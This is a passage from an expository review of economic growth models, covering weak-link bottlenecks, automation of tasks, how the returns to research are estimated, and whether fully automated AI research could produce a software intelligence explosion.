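The economist William Baumol described a related effect in 1967. When productivity rises quickly in one industry, its products get cheaper and its share of the economy often shrinks, as has happened to farming. Spending shifts to whatever is still hard to produce, so overall growth depends more and more on industries where productivity rises slowly. Aghion and colleagues note that computing speeds have risen by a factor of about 100 billion since the Second World War, yet economic growth has not accelerated.

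Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, call the slow tasks "weak links" and give a formula for their effect. If machines became infinitely productive at tasks that now account for a share s of total costs, output would rise by a factor of

(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ)).

Software makes up about 2% of the American economy, so infinitely productive software would raise output by only 2% if σ = 0.5. They assume cognitive work has a share of one-third, so making it infinitely productive would raise output by 50% if σ = 0.5, and by about 19% at their preferred value of 0.3.

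These gains are small partly because the formula holds the output of all other tasks constant, as if displaced workers did nothing afterwards. In the two-input example, moving everyone from the first input to the second would also double X₂, and output would quadruple instead of doubling. If former office workers could do the remaining jobs as well as the people already in them, the 19% gain would become about 48%, even without new capital. Output would still be finite, but the static formula underestimates the long-run gain, because people can change jobs in the long run.

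Bottlenecks can also come from incentives. Aghion and colleagues describe a model in which machines do the first step of each innovation and people have to finish it. If the machines are very fast, each innovation makes the previous one obsolete almost at once. Nobody can then profit from finishing one, so people stop doing research and growth fades.

### When the tasks left to people keep shrinking

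The calculations so far fix the set of tasks that machines can do. Now let u be the share of tasks left to people, and suppose that machines do all the others at almost no cost. If everyone works on the remaining tasks, output is proportional to

1/u^(1/(1−σ)).

With σ = 0.5 this is 1/u², so halving the share of tasks left to people quadruples output. The long-run outcome depends on how u falls over time.

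| Share of tasks left to people | Output that people's work allows (σ = 0.5) |
|---|---|
| falls from 100% to 5% and stays there | levels off at 400 times its starting value |
| falls in proportion to 1/t | rises as t², so growth slows down |
| falls by 1% a year | grows by 2% a year |
| falls steadily to zero at date T | rises as 1/(T − t)², until machines become the scarce input |

In the last three rows, the share of automated tasks tends to one, but growth can slow down, stay constant or accelerate. Aghion and colleagues simulate the case where u falls by a constant percentage a year. In their simulation, growth settles at 2%, and labour still earns about two-thirds of income even though the share of tasks done by people shrinks towards zero, because those tasks are the expensive ones.

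The same arithmetic applies to research. As machines take over research tasks, a fixed number of researchers can concentrate on the share u that is left to people. With σ = 0.5 and u falling by 1% a year, effective research effort grows by 2% a year. If φ = −1, knowledge then grows by 1% a year with no increase in the number of researchers. Automation can therefore replace population growth as the source of steady growth in Jones's earlier model, but it produces an explosion only if it speeds up as knowledge grows.

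### Looking for signs in the data

If capital and labour are good substitutes (σ above one), an explosion doesn't require machines to do every task. If capital is the first input in the two-input table, a hundredfold increase in capital raises its share of income from 50% to 91% when σ = 2, but lowers it to 1% when σ = 0.5. A rising capital share is therefore a possible warning sign of an explosion.

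The economist William Nordhaus used this idea, among others, in a 2021 paper to test whether an economic singularity was approaching. In his main model, σ is above one and the productivity of capital grows exponentially. Capital's share of income should then rise toward 100%, and productivity growth should speed up. Most of his tests came out negative, including the one for faster productivity growth. Capital's share had been rising, as the model requires, but so slowly that extrapolating the trend put the singularity about a century or more away. He concluded that the singularity was not near.

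More recent figures are similar. According to Jones and Tonetti, capital's share in American private business was 35% in 1950, 33% in 2000 and 42% in 2023. If it kept rising at the rate it has since 2000, it would reach 100% in about 150 years.

These tests are good evidence that no explosion was well under way by Nordhaus's time, but they are weaker evidence about the future, partly because capital's share need not approach 100%. In the simulation by Aghion and colleagues, capital's share rises from zero but levels off at about a third, even though the share of automated tasks tends to one. In one simulation by Jones and Tonetti, output explodes while capital's share settles at about 36%. A steady capital share could mean that automation has stalled, or that machines are taking over new tasks just as fast as the already automated ones get cheaper.

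### The case for 30% growth

Davidson asks whether world output could grow by more than 30% a year before 2100, not whether it could become infinite. At 30% a year, output doubles about every 2.6 years. A model with a singularity needs to be accurate only up to that growth rate to support his case.

He argues that AI could restore the feedback that population once provided, with output paying for more AI systems instead of more people. Another of his arguments is that most models economists designed to explain steady growth in the 20th century predict explosive growth if capital can replace labour very effectively. He also argues that the growth rate has risen greatly over history, and that 120 years of steady growth are not enough to rule out another increase.

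The argument from ordinary growth models seems the strongest, because it doesn't depend on doubtful estimates of ancient populations. It relies on the condition φ + κ/(1 − α) > 1, which enough automation can satisfy even if ideas are getting harder to find. But the argument holds only if machines can replace people to that degree.

Davidson also considers a survey in which every expert thought it at least 90% likely that growth in income per person would average less than 5% a year until 2100. He gives this limited weight because the experts rated their own expertise at 6 out of 10 on average, and the survey showed them growth rates only for the 20th century. He concludes that explosive growth is plausible but far from certain, and that stagnation is plausible too.

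### Weak links in the American record

Jones and Tonetti tried to measure how automation has affected growth so far. They asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list the essential tasks in several industries and estimate how far machines had taken over each one in different years. By these estimates, machines did 33% of tasks in American private business in 1950 and 81% in 2023. They combined the estimates with official data on capital, labour and output, and assumed σ = 0.3.

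They found that machines' productivity at their tasks had grown at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people's. If no more tasks had been automated after 1950, the economy would have lost at least 87% of its later productivity growth. Most of the growth came from using machines for more tasks, and better tractors alone would not have helped much for long.

These results depend heavily on ChatGPT's estimates, which Jones and Tonetti call a "heroic measurement". If automation was half as fast as estimated, the lower bound falls from 3.6 points to 0.1.

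They then built a model of the future in which people spend part of their output on research, and ideas make machines more productive. They set φ = −2 and λ = 1, so ideas get harder to find very quickly. If machines keep improving at the rate they have across private business as a whole, growth rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075, and income in 2060 is 13% above its old trend. If all machines improve as fast as those in the computer industry, growth starts at 4.2% and approaches 10% by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always require people.

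For each speed, they also tried different assumptions about the last tasks to be automated. If machines can eventually do everything, growth explodes. If 3% of tasks always require people, growth eventually falls to the rate at which people get better at those tasks, which they set at 0.5% a year. In an intermediate case, the share of tasks left to people shrinks toward zero but never reaches it.

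In this middle case, the outcome depends on a number they call Φ, which is the returns to research, λ/(1 − φ), multiplied by the percentage rise in output that results from a 1% rise in ideas once capital has adjusted. Growth explodes if Φ is above one. They estimate Φ at 2.06 for computers and 0.95 for private business. With population growing by 1% a year, a Φ of 0.95 implies that growth eventually reaches 19% a year, though only after a very long time. At 0.9 the long-run rate would be 9%, and at one there would be no finite rate. The data are not nearly good enough to tell these values apart.

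In the computer case, the explosion takes about 40 years. Jones and Tonetti note that one might expect it sooner, and explain that weak links dampen it. They also roughly approximate their model with a single equation that has Φ as its exponent and reaches infinity in 23 years. But Φ is the wrong exponent for that equation. If output is a power of the stock of ideas, their research equation gives output an exponent of 1 + λ(1 − 1/Φ), or about 1.51. Starting from 4.2% growth, the formula 1/(bg) then gives about 46 years. Weak links do matter, because they lower Φ, but there is no extra delay to explain.

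Their paper is a preliminary draft, and its numbers have changed between versions. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, cites an earlier version in which an explosion might become detectable some time after 2100. He thinks economists and AI researchers disagree mainly about how much such bottlenecks limit growth.

### Machines that learn from production

*Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026) replaces ideas with data. In the model, every task produces data as a by-product, and AI systems learn from the data to do the task better. The productivity of machines at a task is proportional to D^η, where D is the data that people and machines have produced by doing it. η is between zero and one, so each extra unit of data helps less than the one before.

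Data alone produce only slowing growth. If machines do all the work and capital is fixed, dD/dt is proportional to D^η with η < 1, so the growth rate of D falls as D rises. While people still work, the share of tasks left to them falls only as a power of time, as in the second row of the table for u.

Adding investment changes the result. Suppose again that machines do everything, and that capital doesn't wear out. Output is D^η K. It adds to data one for one and to capital at the rate s, so K eventually becomes proportional to D, and

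dD/dt ≈ s D^(1+η).

The exponent is above one for every positive η, so data and output become infinite in finite time. If data are growing by 2% a year at the start of this phase, the singularity is about 100 years away when η = 0.5 and 500 years away when η = 0.1. In the full model, capital wears out and people do some of the work at first, but the economy still explodes.

Unlike Nordhaus, Farboodi and colleagues don't need σ to be above one. In their model, tasks can be poor substitutes for one another, but a machine and a person are perfect substitutes within each task. As machines take over more tasks, capital replaces labour much more easily than σ would suggest. Estimates that put the elasticity between capital and labour below one therefore count against Nordhaus's route to a singularity, but they don't rule out a route through automation.

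The weakest part of the model is the link from data to productivity. Researchers have found that the errors of language models fall roughly as a power of the amount of training data. Farboodi and colleagues assume that productivity is the reciprocal of the error, possibly raised to some power, which they admit is a substantial assumption. Halving an AI system's error rate from 2% to 1% does not necessarily double its productivity. The explosion requires productivity to keep rising forever, but in many real tasks it might level off once errors are rare.

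Data from one task can also help with others, but this doesn't always make automation spread faster. Farboodi and colleagues give an example where a few industries, such as software, learn quickly from their own data. They become so productive that they draw capital from the rest of the economy, which can delay automation there.

### The last tasks

These models differ in whether they assume that machines will eventually do every essential task. Farboodi and colleagues assume they will, because accumulating data raises machines' productivity at each task without limit. Davidson's argument depends on AI being able to replace people very effectively. Jones and Tonetti leave the question open. It doesn't arise in Nordhaus's main model, because no task is essential when σ is above one.

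Past growth can't show which of Jones and Tonetti's three cases will happen. If machines improve at the historical rate, all three look the same for the next 75 years, although one ends in an explosion and another in growth of 0.5%. Jones and Tonetti suggest several tasks that people may keep for decades, including comforting a patient with dementia, rewiring an old building and playing professional sport. These tasks are hard to automate for different reasons. Better robots might do the rewiring, but spectators may want to watch human athletes however good the machines are.

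Forecasts also differ on timing. Jones (2026) argues in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that growth will speed up only once machines have taken over the vast majority of weak links, which delays the large gains. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) accepts much of this reasoning but expects automation sooner, with growth of at least 30% a year by 2040. The fastest scenario it attributes to Jones and Tonetti reaches 13% by then.

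Output could still grow a great deal under a permanent bottleneck. Jones and Tonetti estimate that people now do about 19% of tasks. If that share fell to 3% and stayed there, the limit that human labor places on output would rise about 14-fold at σ = 0.3, provided that workers could move to the remaining tasks. Spread over thirty years, that rise would be about 9% a year, roughly five times the growth rate of American income per person since 1870.

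## How well can the returns to research be measured?

In Jones and Tonetti's model, growth explodes if a number they estimate at 0.95 is really above one. Much of that number comes from the returns to research, r = λ/β. Researchers can't observe r directly, so they have to infer it from how much research people do and how much progress follows, both of which are hard to measure.

### Dividing one growth rate by another

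The simplest method divides the growth rate of knowledge by the growth rate of research effort. In Jones's version of the idea production function, knowledge growth settles at g = λn/β when research effort grows at n a year, so

r = λ/β = g/n.

American research effort has grown by about 4% a year and total factor productivity (output per combined unit of labour and capital) by about 1.25%, which gives r = 0.31. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) puts the growth of research effort worldwide at less than 5% a year, so the world as a whole is probably similar. With r = 0.31, permanently doubling research effort eventually makes the economy about 24% more productive.

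We can infer only the ratio of the two values from steady growth. Each pair of values in the next table fits the same history of 4% and 1.25%. The last three columns show what would happen if effort suddenly doubled and then kept growing by 4% a year.

| λ | β | Growth just after effort doubles | Growth 20 years later | Eventual gain in A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.2 | 2.50% | 1.61% | 24% |
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 1.77% | 1.56% | 24% |
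| 0.25 | 0.8 | 1.49% | 1.44% | 24% |

To separate λ from β, researchers would need to measure growth soon after a large, sudden change in research effort, because after twenty years the growth rates in the three rows differ by less than 0.2 percentage points.

If research effort rises in proportion to A, the ratio r is enough to determine whether knowledge becomes infinite in finite time, which happens when r is above one. But the date depends on the difference b = λ − β, so halving both λ and β doubles the time to infinity without changing r.

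The method also assumes that growth is already steady, which is often false in a young field. Suppose λ and β are both one, so the true r is one. Suppose also that effort grows by 10% a year and knowledge starts out growing by 20%. Dividing the average growth rate of knowledge by that of effort gives r = 1.5 over the first ten years and 1.2 over the first thirty. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024), a survey of estimation methods, recommends this simple ratio only for rough calculations. It shows that the ratio works well outside steady growth if effort keeps rising and λ is large, but can mislead if λ is small.

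### Chips, crops and medicine

An estimate for the whole economy can't test the models of Young and Howitt, in which researchers spread over a growing range of products. Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb therefore looked at individual products as well as the whole economy in their 2020 paper *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*

They defined research productivity as the growth rate of some measure of progress divided by the number of researchers working on it. Since most of their data were on spending, they divided spending by the wages of highly educated workers to get an effective number of researchers.

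| Case | Rise in research effort | Progress | Implied r |
|---|---|---|---|
| American economy, 1930s to 2000s | 23-fold | productivity growth fell by almost half | 0.3 |
| Computer chips, from the early 1970s to 2014 | 18-fold | transistors per chip kept doubling about every two years | 5 |
| Corn seeds, 1969 to 2009 | 23-fold | yield per acre nearly doubled | 0.2 |
| New drugs, from 1970 to the mid-2010s | 9-fold | yearly approvals rose less than twofold | – |

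Research productivity fell in all four cases, by a factor of about 41 for the economy, 18 for chips and 5 for drugs. The paper also covers years of life saved from cancer and heart disease, for which research productivity generally fell in later decades.

Yet r is about sixteen times as high for chips as for the economy. Ideas got harder to find in both, with research productivity falling by 5% to 7% a year. But chips improved by about 35% a year, much faster than the economy, so their research productivity fell much less per doubling. To keep growth steady, research effort has to rise by only about 15% each time the number of transistors on a chip doubles, but about ninefold each time the productivity of the whole economy doubles.

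Research productivity is defined in terms of percentage growth, so it falls even if φ = 0. The results are therefore strong evidence against φ = 1, but they don't show that researchers add less in absolute terms than they used to.

### What counts as research, and what counts as progress?

Most objections to these estimates concern the data. Bloom and his colleagues wanted to include the falling price of light, for example, but it depended on research into generators, fluorescent bulbs and LEDs, and they didn't know how to add it all up. They left out several cases for similar reasons. The cases they kept have the clearest link between research and result, and may not be typical.

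Measuring r also requires deciding whose research to count. Erdil and colleagues point out that in computer chess, one could count the few people who work on the best programs or everyone who works on game-playing software. When a field is new, the narrow group often grows much faster because it starts from almost nothing, so counting only that group gives a lower estimate of r for the same progress.

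Adjusting for wages doesn't fully correct for differences in researchers' quality. If the best candidates become researchers first, later recruits add less than the average. Effective effort then grows more slowly than the estimated number of researchers, so the estimate of r is too low. Leaving out other inputs makes the estimate too high. If software improves partly because researchers can run larger experiments, counting only researchers wrongly attributes the gains from more computing power to them.

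Progress is no easier to measure. Total factor productivity is the part of economic growth that remains after economists account for labour, capital and usually education. Erdil and colleagues compare two estimates of its growth in China since 1978. One is 3.6% a year, and the other, which uses a different series for total output, is roughly zero. If research effort grew by 6% a year, to take an arbitrary figure, r would be 0.6 by the first estimate and roughly zero by the second.

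Productivity can also rise without new ideas, for instance when discrimination falls and talented people can enter professions that used to exclude them. Attributing that growth to research makes the estimate of r too high. These errors don't all go in the same direction, so correcting one of them doesn't necessarily bring the estimate closer to the truth.

### Separating λ from β

With more detailed data, one can try to estimate λ and β separately. Taking logarithms of the growth equation gives

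log(growth rate of A) = log δ + λ log S − β log A,

which looks like an ordinary regression. But if effort and knowledge have both risen steadily, log S and log A follow nearly the same line, and the regression can't tell a high λ with a high β from a low λ with a low β. The left side also has no value in a year when measured productivity falls, as it often does in a recession.

Integrating the equation avoids the second problem. Over any period from t₁ to t₂,

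A(t₂)^β − A(t₁)^β = βδ ∫ S^λ dt.

Each period between measurements of A gives one equation, and there are three unknowns, so Erdil and colleagues note that one needs at least four measurements, and more if progress is partly random. They therefore add randomness to the model and look for the values that make the observed history most likely, or combine the data with a prior guess when data are scarce. The estimates also depend on the kind of randomness assumed. Stockfish, a leading chess program, improved suddenly in 2020 when its developers added a neural network. A model that allows only small, smooth fluctuations can give biased estimates when the data include such a jump.

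Their most worrying finding is that better statistics often don't help. In many cases, no measure of research effort makes the model fit significantly better than setting λ to zero, which would mean that research effort had no effect on progress. Few people believe that. More likely, the series are too short or noisy to show the effect, in which case they can't show its size either.

Older estimates vary widely. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) collects estimates from the literature, many based on patents. The exponent on research effort runs from 0.10 to 0.85, and the exponent on existing knowledge, φ, from 0.02 to 1.44. Estimates from a single study by Michael Porter and Scott Stern span most of the range in φ, from 0.02 to 1.19, depending on the version of their model. Some values of φ are above one, the threshold for a blow-up with constant research effort.

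Pedro Neves and Tiago Sequeira's two reviews of many such studies give less extreme estimates. Erdil and colleagues summarise them as finding that returns to existing knowledge diminish only weakly (φ is a little below one), while returns to research effort diminish fairly strongly (λ is well below one). The value of r is still very uncertain, because its denominator, β = 1 − φ, is small, so a small change in φ changes r a lot. With λ = 0.3, r is 1.5 if φ is 0.8, and 3 if φ is 0.9.

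Some of the gap between these figures and the 0.31 for the whole economy probably comes from what the studies count as knowledge. A 10% increase in the stock of patents may raise productivity by much less than 10%.

### Software, and a λ above one

Estimates for software tend to be higher. In September 2026, a group of 22 researchers led by Alan Chan published a working paper on the automation of AI research. Its central values, λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, imply an r of about 1.39, according to Li and colleagues. The paper builds partly on estimates by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill. A Chinese press account, Dong's *The first paper on recursive self-improvement by "AI godfather" Hinton* (2026), reports that the paper cites central estimates of about 1.2 to 1.9 from the history of three fields of AI research.

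Those are only the central estimates, and one that the paper cites has a 90% range from 0.73 to 2.09. Li and colleagues fitted a bell curve on a logarithmic scale to this range, which gives a 74% chance that r is above one. They chose the curve's shape for illustration, and the calculation assumes the range is correct. *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, the Centre for the Governance of AI's summary of the working paper, also calls the evidence for a radical acceleration preliminary.

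The value of λ is surprisingly high, because duplicated work should keep it below one. With λ = 1.40, doubling the number of researchers produces 2.6 times as much new knowledge per year. A small field might work like this for a while, if adding researchers lets them specialise more or share tools that one group could not afford to build. This is less plausible for a field that already has thousands of researchers.

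A high λ could also come from an input that the researchers' data left out. Suppose that knowledge grows as

dA/dt ∝ L^0.5 C^0.5 A^(1−β),

where L is the number of researchers and C is the computing power for their experiments. Doubling both would exactly double new knowledge. Now suppose that computing power rose by 18% whenever the number of researchers rose by 10%, so that C was roughly proportional to L^1.8. An estimate that counted only researchers would find λ = 0.5 + 0.5 × 1.8 = 1.4. With β = 1.01, it would put r at 1.39. But adding researchers without adding computers would have an r of only 0.5.

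These exponents are invented, and Chan's estimate may have a different explanation. But past data in which people and computers increased together are a poor guide to what happens when only one increases, so even a precise estimate of r could lead to a wrong prediction in that case.

### The choice of yardstick

So far, r has seemed to be a fact about a field of research. It also depends on the units of progress. Suppose that one person measures A and another measures B = A^m. B's growth rate is m times A's, so for the same research effort

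r for B = m × (r for A).

λ is the same on both scales, and β is m times smaller on the second. As in the two versions of Kremer's model, technology can multiply all output or only labour. If labour's share of income is two-thirds, the second measure is the first raised to the power 1.5, and the r of 0.31 for the American economy becomes 0.47.

The difference is larger in chess. A chess program can be measured by its Elo points, its odds of winning, or how little computation it needs to play as well as an earlier version. Erdil and colleagues track Stockfish by the last measure. If doubling the computation adds 50 Elo points, which multiplies the odds by 1.33, then an r of 1.5 measured by computation is only 0.62 measured by odds.

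Erdil and colleagues suggest choosing a scale on which exponentially growing effort eventually produces exponential progress. This criterion rules out Elo points if they rise linearly, but it doesn't decide between odds and computation, since both rise exponentially. For a feedback loop, the right scale depends on how progress adds to research effort. If halving the computation each artificial researcher needs lets a laboratory run twice as many of them, computational efficiency is the right scale for comparing r with one, and other scales have different thresholds.

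Taking a logarithm changes the value of r and can also make growth no longer look superexponential, since it turns a double exponential into an ordinary exponential. But Ord points out that growth that reaches infinity in finite time still does so after taking a logarithm.

This is correct for the complete growth rule, but it does not carry over to an exponent that someone has estimated from limited data. Take the earlier rule

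dA/dt = 0.02 A(1 + log A),

and let B = 1 + log A. The same process then follows dB/dt = 0.02B. Someone who measures A near its starting value of 1 finds an exponent of 2, which under a power law would mean a singularity. Someone who measures B finds an exponent of exactly 1, which means no singularity. The first observer is wrong, because A is finite at every date. Both measured accurately, but the first assumed a power law on a scale where the rule isn't one.

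Ord's result also doesn't hold for a scale with a maximum, such as reliability. He applies this point to the time horizon used by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. An AI system's time horizon is the time a skilled person needs for tasks at which the system succeeds half of the time.

Suppose a system makes a fatal mistake at a constant rate of 1% per hour of work, and its developers reduce that rate by 0.1 percentage points each month.

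| Month | Mistakes per hour | Success on a one-hour task | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 99.0% | 69 hours |
| 5 | 0.5% | 99.5% | 139 hours |
| 9 | 0.1% | 99.9% | 693 hours |
| 10 | 0 | 100% | infinite |

The time horizon follows a hyperbola and becomes infinite in month 10, while the success rate on one-hour tasks has risen by only one percentage point. Ord calls this a coordinate singularity, a term from physics for a singularity that comes from how a quantity is measured. A system with an infinite horizon would never fail at the kind of task in the test. It might still be unable to learn on the job or come up with original ideas, and another system might do the same tasks with far less computing power.

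### How much data would reveal an acceleration?

Even with the right scale, an observer must see a certain amount of progress to tell acceleration from steady growth. Li and colleagues calculated the minimum for an ideal observer. In their model, knowledge rises in separate improvements of equal size, which arrive at random. The average wait between improvements stays the same under steady exponential growth. If growth is accelerating, improvements arrive at a rate proportional to A^b, so each one shortens the average wait for the next.

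The observer sees every improvement and knows the starting rate. The observer also knows exactly how fast the rate would rise under acceleration, and only has to decide which of the two cases is true. The observer makes one decision after n improvements, with at most a 5% chance of error in either case. If each improvement multiplies A by 1 + h, the number needed is approximately

n = 3.19 / (b log(1 + h))^(2/3).

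With Chan's central values, b = 1.40 − 1.01 = 0.39. If each improvement is 10%, it raises the arrival rate by only 3.8%. The formula then gives about 29 improvements, and an exact calculation gives 30.

The power of two-thirds arises because evidence accumulates at an increasing rate. After k improvements, the two cases differ by k small steps in the arrival rate, and the next waiting time provides evidence roughly in proportion to k². The total evidence after n improvements therefore grows as n³. Even with this acceleration, a smaller b takes much longer to detect. With b = 0.1, the formula gives 71 improvements of 10% each, by which time A has risen almost 900-fold.

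The next table gives the exact results for b = 0.39. The last column compares the expected time left before infinity with the expected time at the start.

| Size of each improvement | Number needed | Rise in A by then | Expected time left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 130 | 3.6-fold | 60% |
| 10% | 30 | 17-fold | 33% |
| 100% | 9 | 512-fold | 9% |
| 900% | 5 | 100,000-fold | 1% |

Many small improvements give much more information about the returns to research than a few large ones, because the random waiting times between them average out. If progress comes mostly from rare breakthroughs, even an ideal observer can't recognise the acceleration until most of the time before the model reaches infinity has passed.

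Real observers may not know the starting rate. In that case, Li and colleagues expect the number of improvements needed to rise by a factor of about 1.6, to roughly 45 improvements of 10%, though they have not proved it. If b could be any positive number, however small, no fixed number of improvements is enough.

An economy growing at 2% a year would take about 140 years to achieve 29 improvements of 10%. AI software improves much faster and could make that much progress within a year or two, but the size of each improvement isn't immediately known. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an internal model. Three were withdrawn a day later, after someone found a sign error. Li and colleagues use the release as an example of the difference between producing a result and knowing that it is correct. Anyone counting improvements has to check them first and decide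 whether a minor lemma counts as much as a new method.

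## Does automating AI research meet the condition for a blow-up?

Suppose AI systems can do everything that the researchers at an AI company do. The amount of research then depends on how many copies of these systems the company can run at once. Better software lets the company run more copies on the same computers, and the additional copies improve the software further.

Let A be software efficiency, so that doubling A halves the computing power each artificial researcher needs, and let C be the computing power that runs them. Research effort is

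S = CA.

Ord puts this into the idea production function:

dA/dt = δ(CA)^λ A^(1−β) = δC^λ A^(1+λ−β).

If C is constant, this is a power law with b = λ − β. Doubling A doubles the number of researchers, which multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ, but it also makes ideas harder to find, which divides the growth rate by 2^β. A therefore becomes infinite in finite time if λ is greater than β, that is, if r is above one.

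Software is a natural place to look for such a loop. A company can put improved software back to work almost at once, whereas better hardware usually takes years to manufacture, as Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) point out in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, the working paper that the estimate of r = 1.39 comes from.

Ord calls this an "efficiency explosion" rather than an intelligence explosion because A measures efficiency. He treats it as something of a lower bound, since artificial researchers could also work on making AI more intelligent. But that holds only if nothing else slows the loop down, and the equation leaves out several things that might.

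### From a doubling time to a date

Li and colleagues take b = 0.39 from Chan's central values. They suppose that software efficiency starts out growing at 15.4% a month, a rate that would double it every 4.5 months if it stayed constant. The formula for the time to infinity then gives

T = 1/(0.39 × 0.154) ≈ 17 months.

The next table keeps the same starting rate and β = 1.01, and varies r.

| r | b | Time to infinity | A after 6 months (start = 1) | A after 12 months |
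|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | −0.20 | never | 2.3 | 4.8 |
| 1 | 0 | never | 2.5 | 6.3 |
| 1.05 | 0.05 | 10.7 years | 2.6 | 7.0 |
| 1.2 | 0.20 | 32 months | 2.8 | 10 |
| 1.39 | 0.39 | 17 months | 3.1 | 26 |
| 1.9 | 0.91 | 7 months | 7.5 | infinite |

After six months, A is only about a third higher with r = 1.39 than with r = 0.8, although the first path reaches infinity within another year and growth on the second is already slowing.

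Li and colleagues call the 17 months an illustration, not a forecast. If the first doubling takes the full 4.5 months, rather than starting at that pace and speeding up, the figure rises to 19 months. The calculation assumes that AI already does all of the research, that r never changes, and that data and computing power for experiments never run short.

Chan and colleagues likewise treat the infinity as the point where the model breaks down. If r stays between about 1.2 and 1.9 after full automation and no other bottleneck appears, they expect the pace of AI progress to rise tenfold within about a year and a half, so that a year of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

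The starting rate is also uncertain, because full automation could cause a sudden jump. Chan and colleagues estimate that one leading developer's computers could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, while such companies now employ thousands. A thousandfold increase in effort would make progress about 32 times as fast if λ = 0.5, and about 16,000 times as fast if λ = 1.40. The second figure is very hard to believe, so λ would probably fall during an increase this large.

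Nor does r < 1 mean that progress must be slow. Companies keep buying computers, and if C grows at n a year, software efficiency eventually grows at

rn/(1 − r).

With r = 0.8, software efficiency eventually grows four times as fast as computing power. If computing power doubled every year, software efficiency would eventually double every three months, with no singularity.

### Older versions of the question

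The statistician I. J. Good introduced the idea in 1965, arguing that a machine better than people at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. He didn't say how much better each new machine would be. Chalmers later called this the key issue and named one possible answer the "proportionality thesis", under which a given increase in a system's intelligence produces an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems it can design.

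Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, compares these returns with k, the average number of further neutrons that one neutron produces in a nuclear reactor. If k is below one, the reaction dies out. In the first reactor, in Chicago in 1942, k was 1.0006 and the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes. He describes a similar range of views about AI. If linear gains in performance take exponentially more thought, self-improvement dies out. If AI systems merely join a world economy that already reinvests its discoveries, growth speeds up gradually. The case for an explosion is that people have never been able to reinvest their discoveries in larger or faster brains, but an AI system could.

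However, k > 1 is a weaker condition than r > 1. In a reactor with a constant k above one, the number of neutrons grows exponentially, because each generation takes the same time. The software loop already grows exponentially at r = 1, and it reaches a singularity if r is above one.

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote a system's rate of improvement as the effort put into improving it divided by its resistance to improvement. In the software loop, effort rises as A^λ and resistance as A^(β−1). For a blow-up, the ratio has to rise faster than A, which again means λ > β. Bostrom's ratio is more general because it doesn't assume power laws, but calculating a blow-up date requires specifying how effort and resistance change.

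### From software alone to linked sectors

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson applied the condition to AI in their 2025 report *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* They assumed that AI had fully automated AI research and that computing power stayed fixed, then asked whether r would be above 1. They estimated that r was between 1 and 4, based on how quickly efficiency had doubled in several areas of software relative to the growth of research inputs.

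Davidson and Thomas Houlden then estimated how far the acceleration might go in *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* (2025). Their central value for r was 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. They let r fall as software approaches its limits, so their model has no lasting singularity. They guessed about a 60% chance that more than three years of AI progress would happen in under one year, and about a 20% chance that more than ten would. The range for r extends well below and well above one, so it can't establish that progress would accelerate at all, and these odds depend heavily on judgement.

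Software and other sectors could meet the condition together, even if software alone does not. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (2026), Davidson, Basil Halperin, Houlden and Anton Korinek model AI as one sector of an economy in which research in each sector can help the others.

Links between two sectors can cause a blow-up even if neither sector would blow up alone. Suppose AI does all the research on both software and chips, and its research effort is proportional to software efficiency multiplied by chip performance. Let the returns to research be r₁ for software and r₂ for chips. In steady growth, software improves at r₁ times the growth rate of research effort, and chips improve at r₂ times that rate. Research effort grows at the sum of these two rates, so it would have to grow at r₁ + r₂ times its own rate, which is possible only if r₁ + r₂ is exactly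 one. If r₁ + r₂ is greater than one, as with returns of 0.7 and 0.4, growth accelerates to a singularity.

If machines do a share f of the research in both sectors and can easily substitute for people, the condition becomes f(r₁ + r₂) > 1. With 1.39 for software and Bloom and his colleagues' estimate of 5 for chips, f has to exceed only about 16%. That figure is much too optimistic because the calculation equates transistors per chip with computing power per dollar, leaves out the years it takes to build a chip factory, and assumes that no research task is a bottleneck.

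Davidson and his co-authors also study automation with such bottlenecks. According to Chan and colleagues' summary of this work, automating both software and hardware research fast enough could in principle still cause an explosion. But they add that nobody has data on which tasks will stay hard to automate or how much those tasks would slow the rest.

### Cheaper researchers and more capable ones

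If AI does only part of the work, research effort may not rise in proportion to A. Suppose that it rises as A^e. The overall exponent is then 1 + λe − β, and a blow-up requires

e > 1/r.

With r = 1.39, a blow-up requires e to be above 0.72, so research effort must increase more than 5.3-fold when software becomes ten times as efficient.

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, objects that the basic software loop treats quantity as a substitute for quality, which implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than the person who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. His model divides research into tasks that are poor substitutes for one another (σ below one), and A raises both efficiency and capability. Efficiency, the amount of research each computer can do on tasks that AI has already mastered, rises as A^η.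 Capability is the share of tasks that AI can do at all, and the share left to people, u, falls as A^(−μ).

Each of these sets its own limit on research effort. If a laboratory has 1,000 human researchers and can run the equivalent of 5,000 artificial ones, total effort can't exceed 6,000, even if AI can do every task. Only better efficiency raises that limit. The other limit comes from the tasks that people still have to do. If the laboratory could run unlimited copies, effort would still be at most

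1,000/u^(1/(1−σ)).

With σ = 0.61 and a tenth of the tasks left to people, this is about 366,000. Only better capability raises it.

In the long run, the limit that rises more slowly controls research effort, so e is the smaller of η and μ/(1−σ). A blow-up therefore requires both

λη/β > 1 and λμ/((1−σ)β) > 1.

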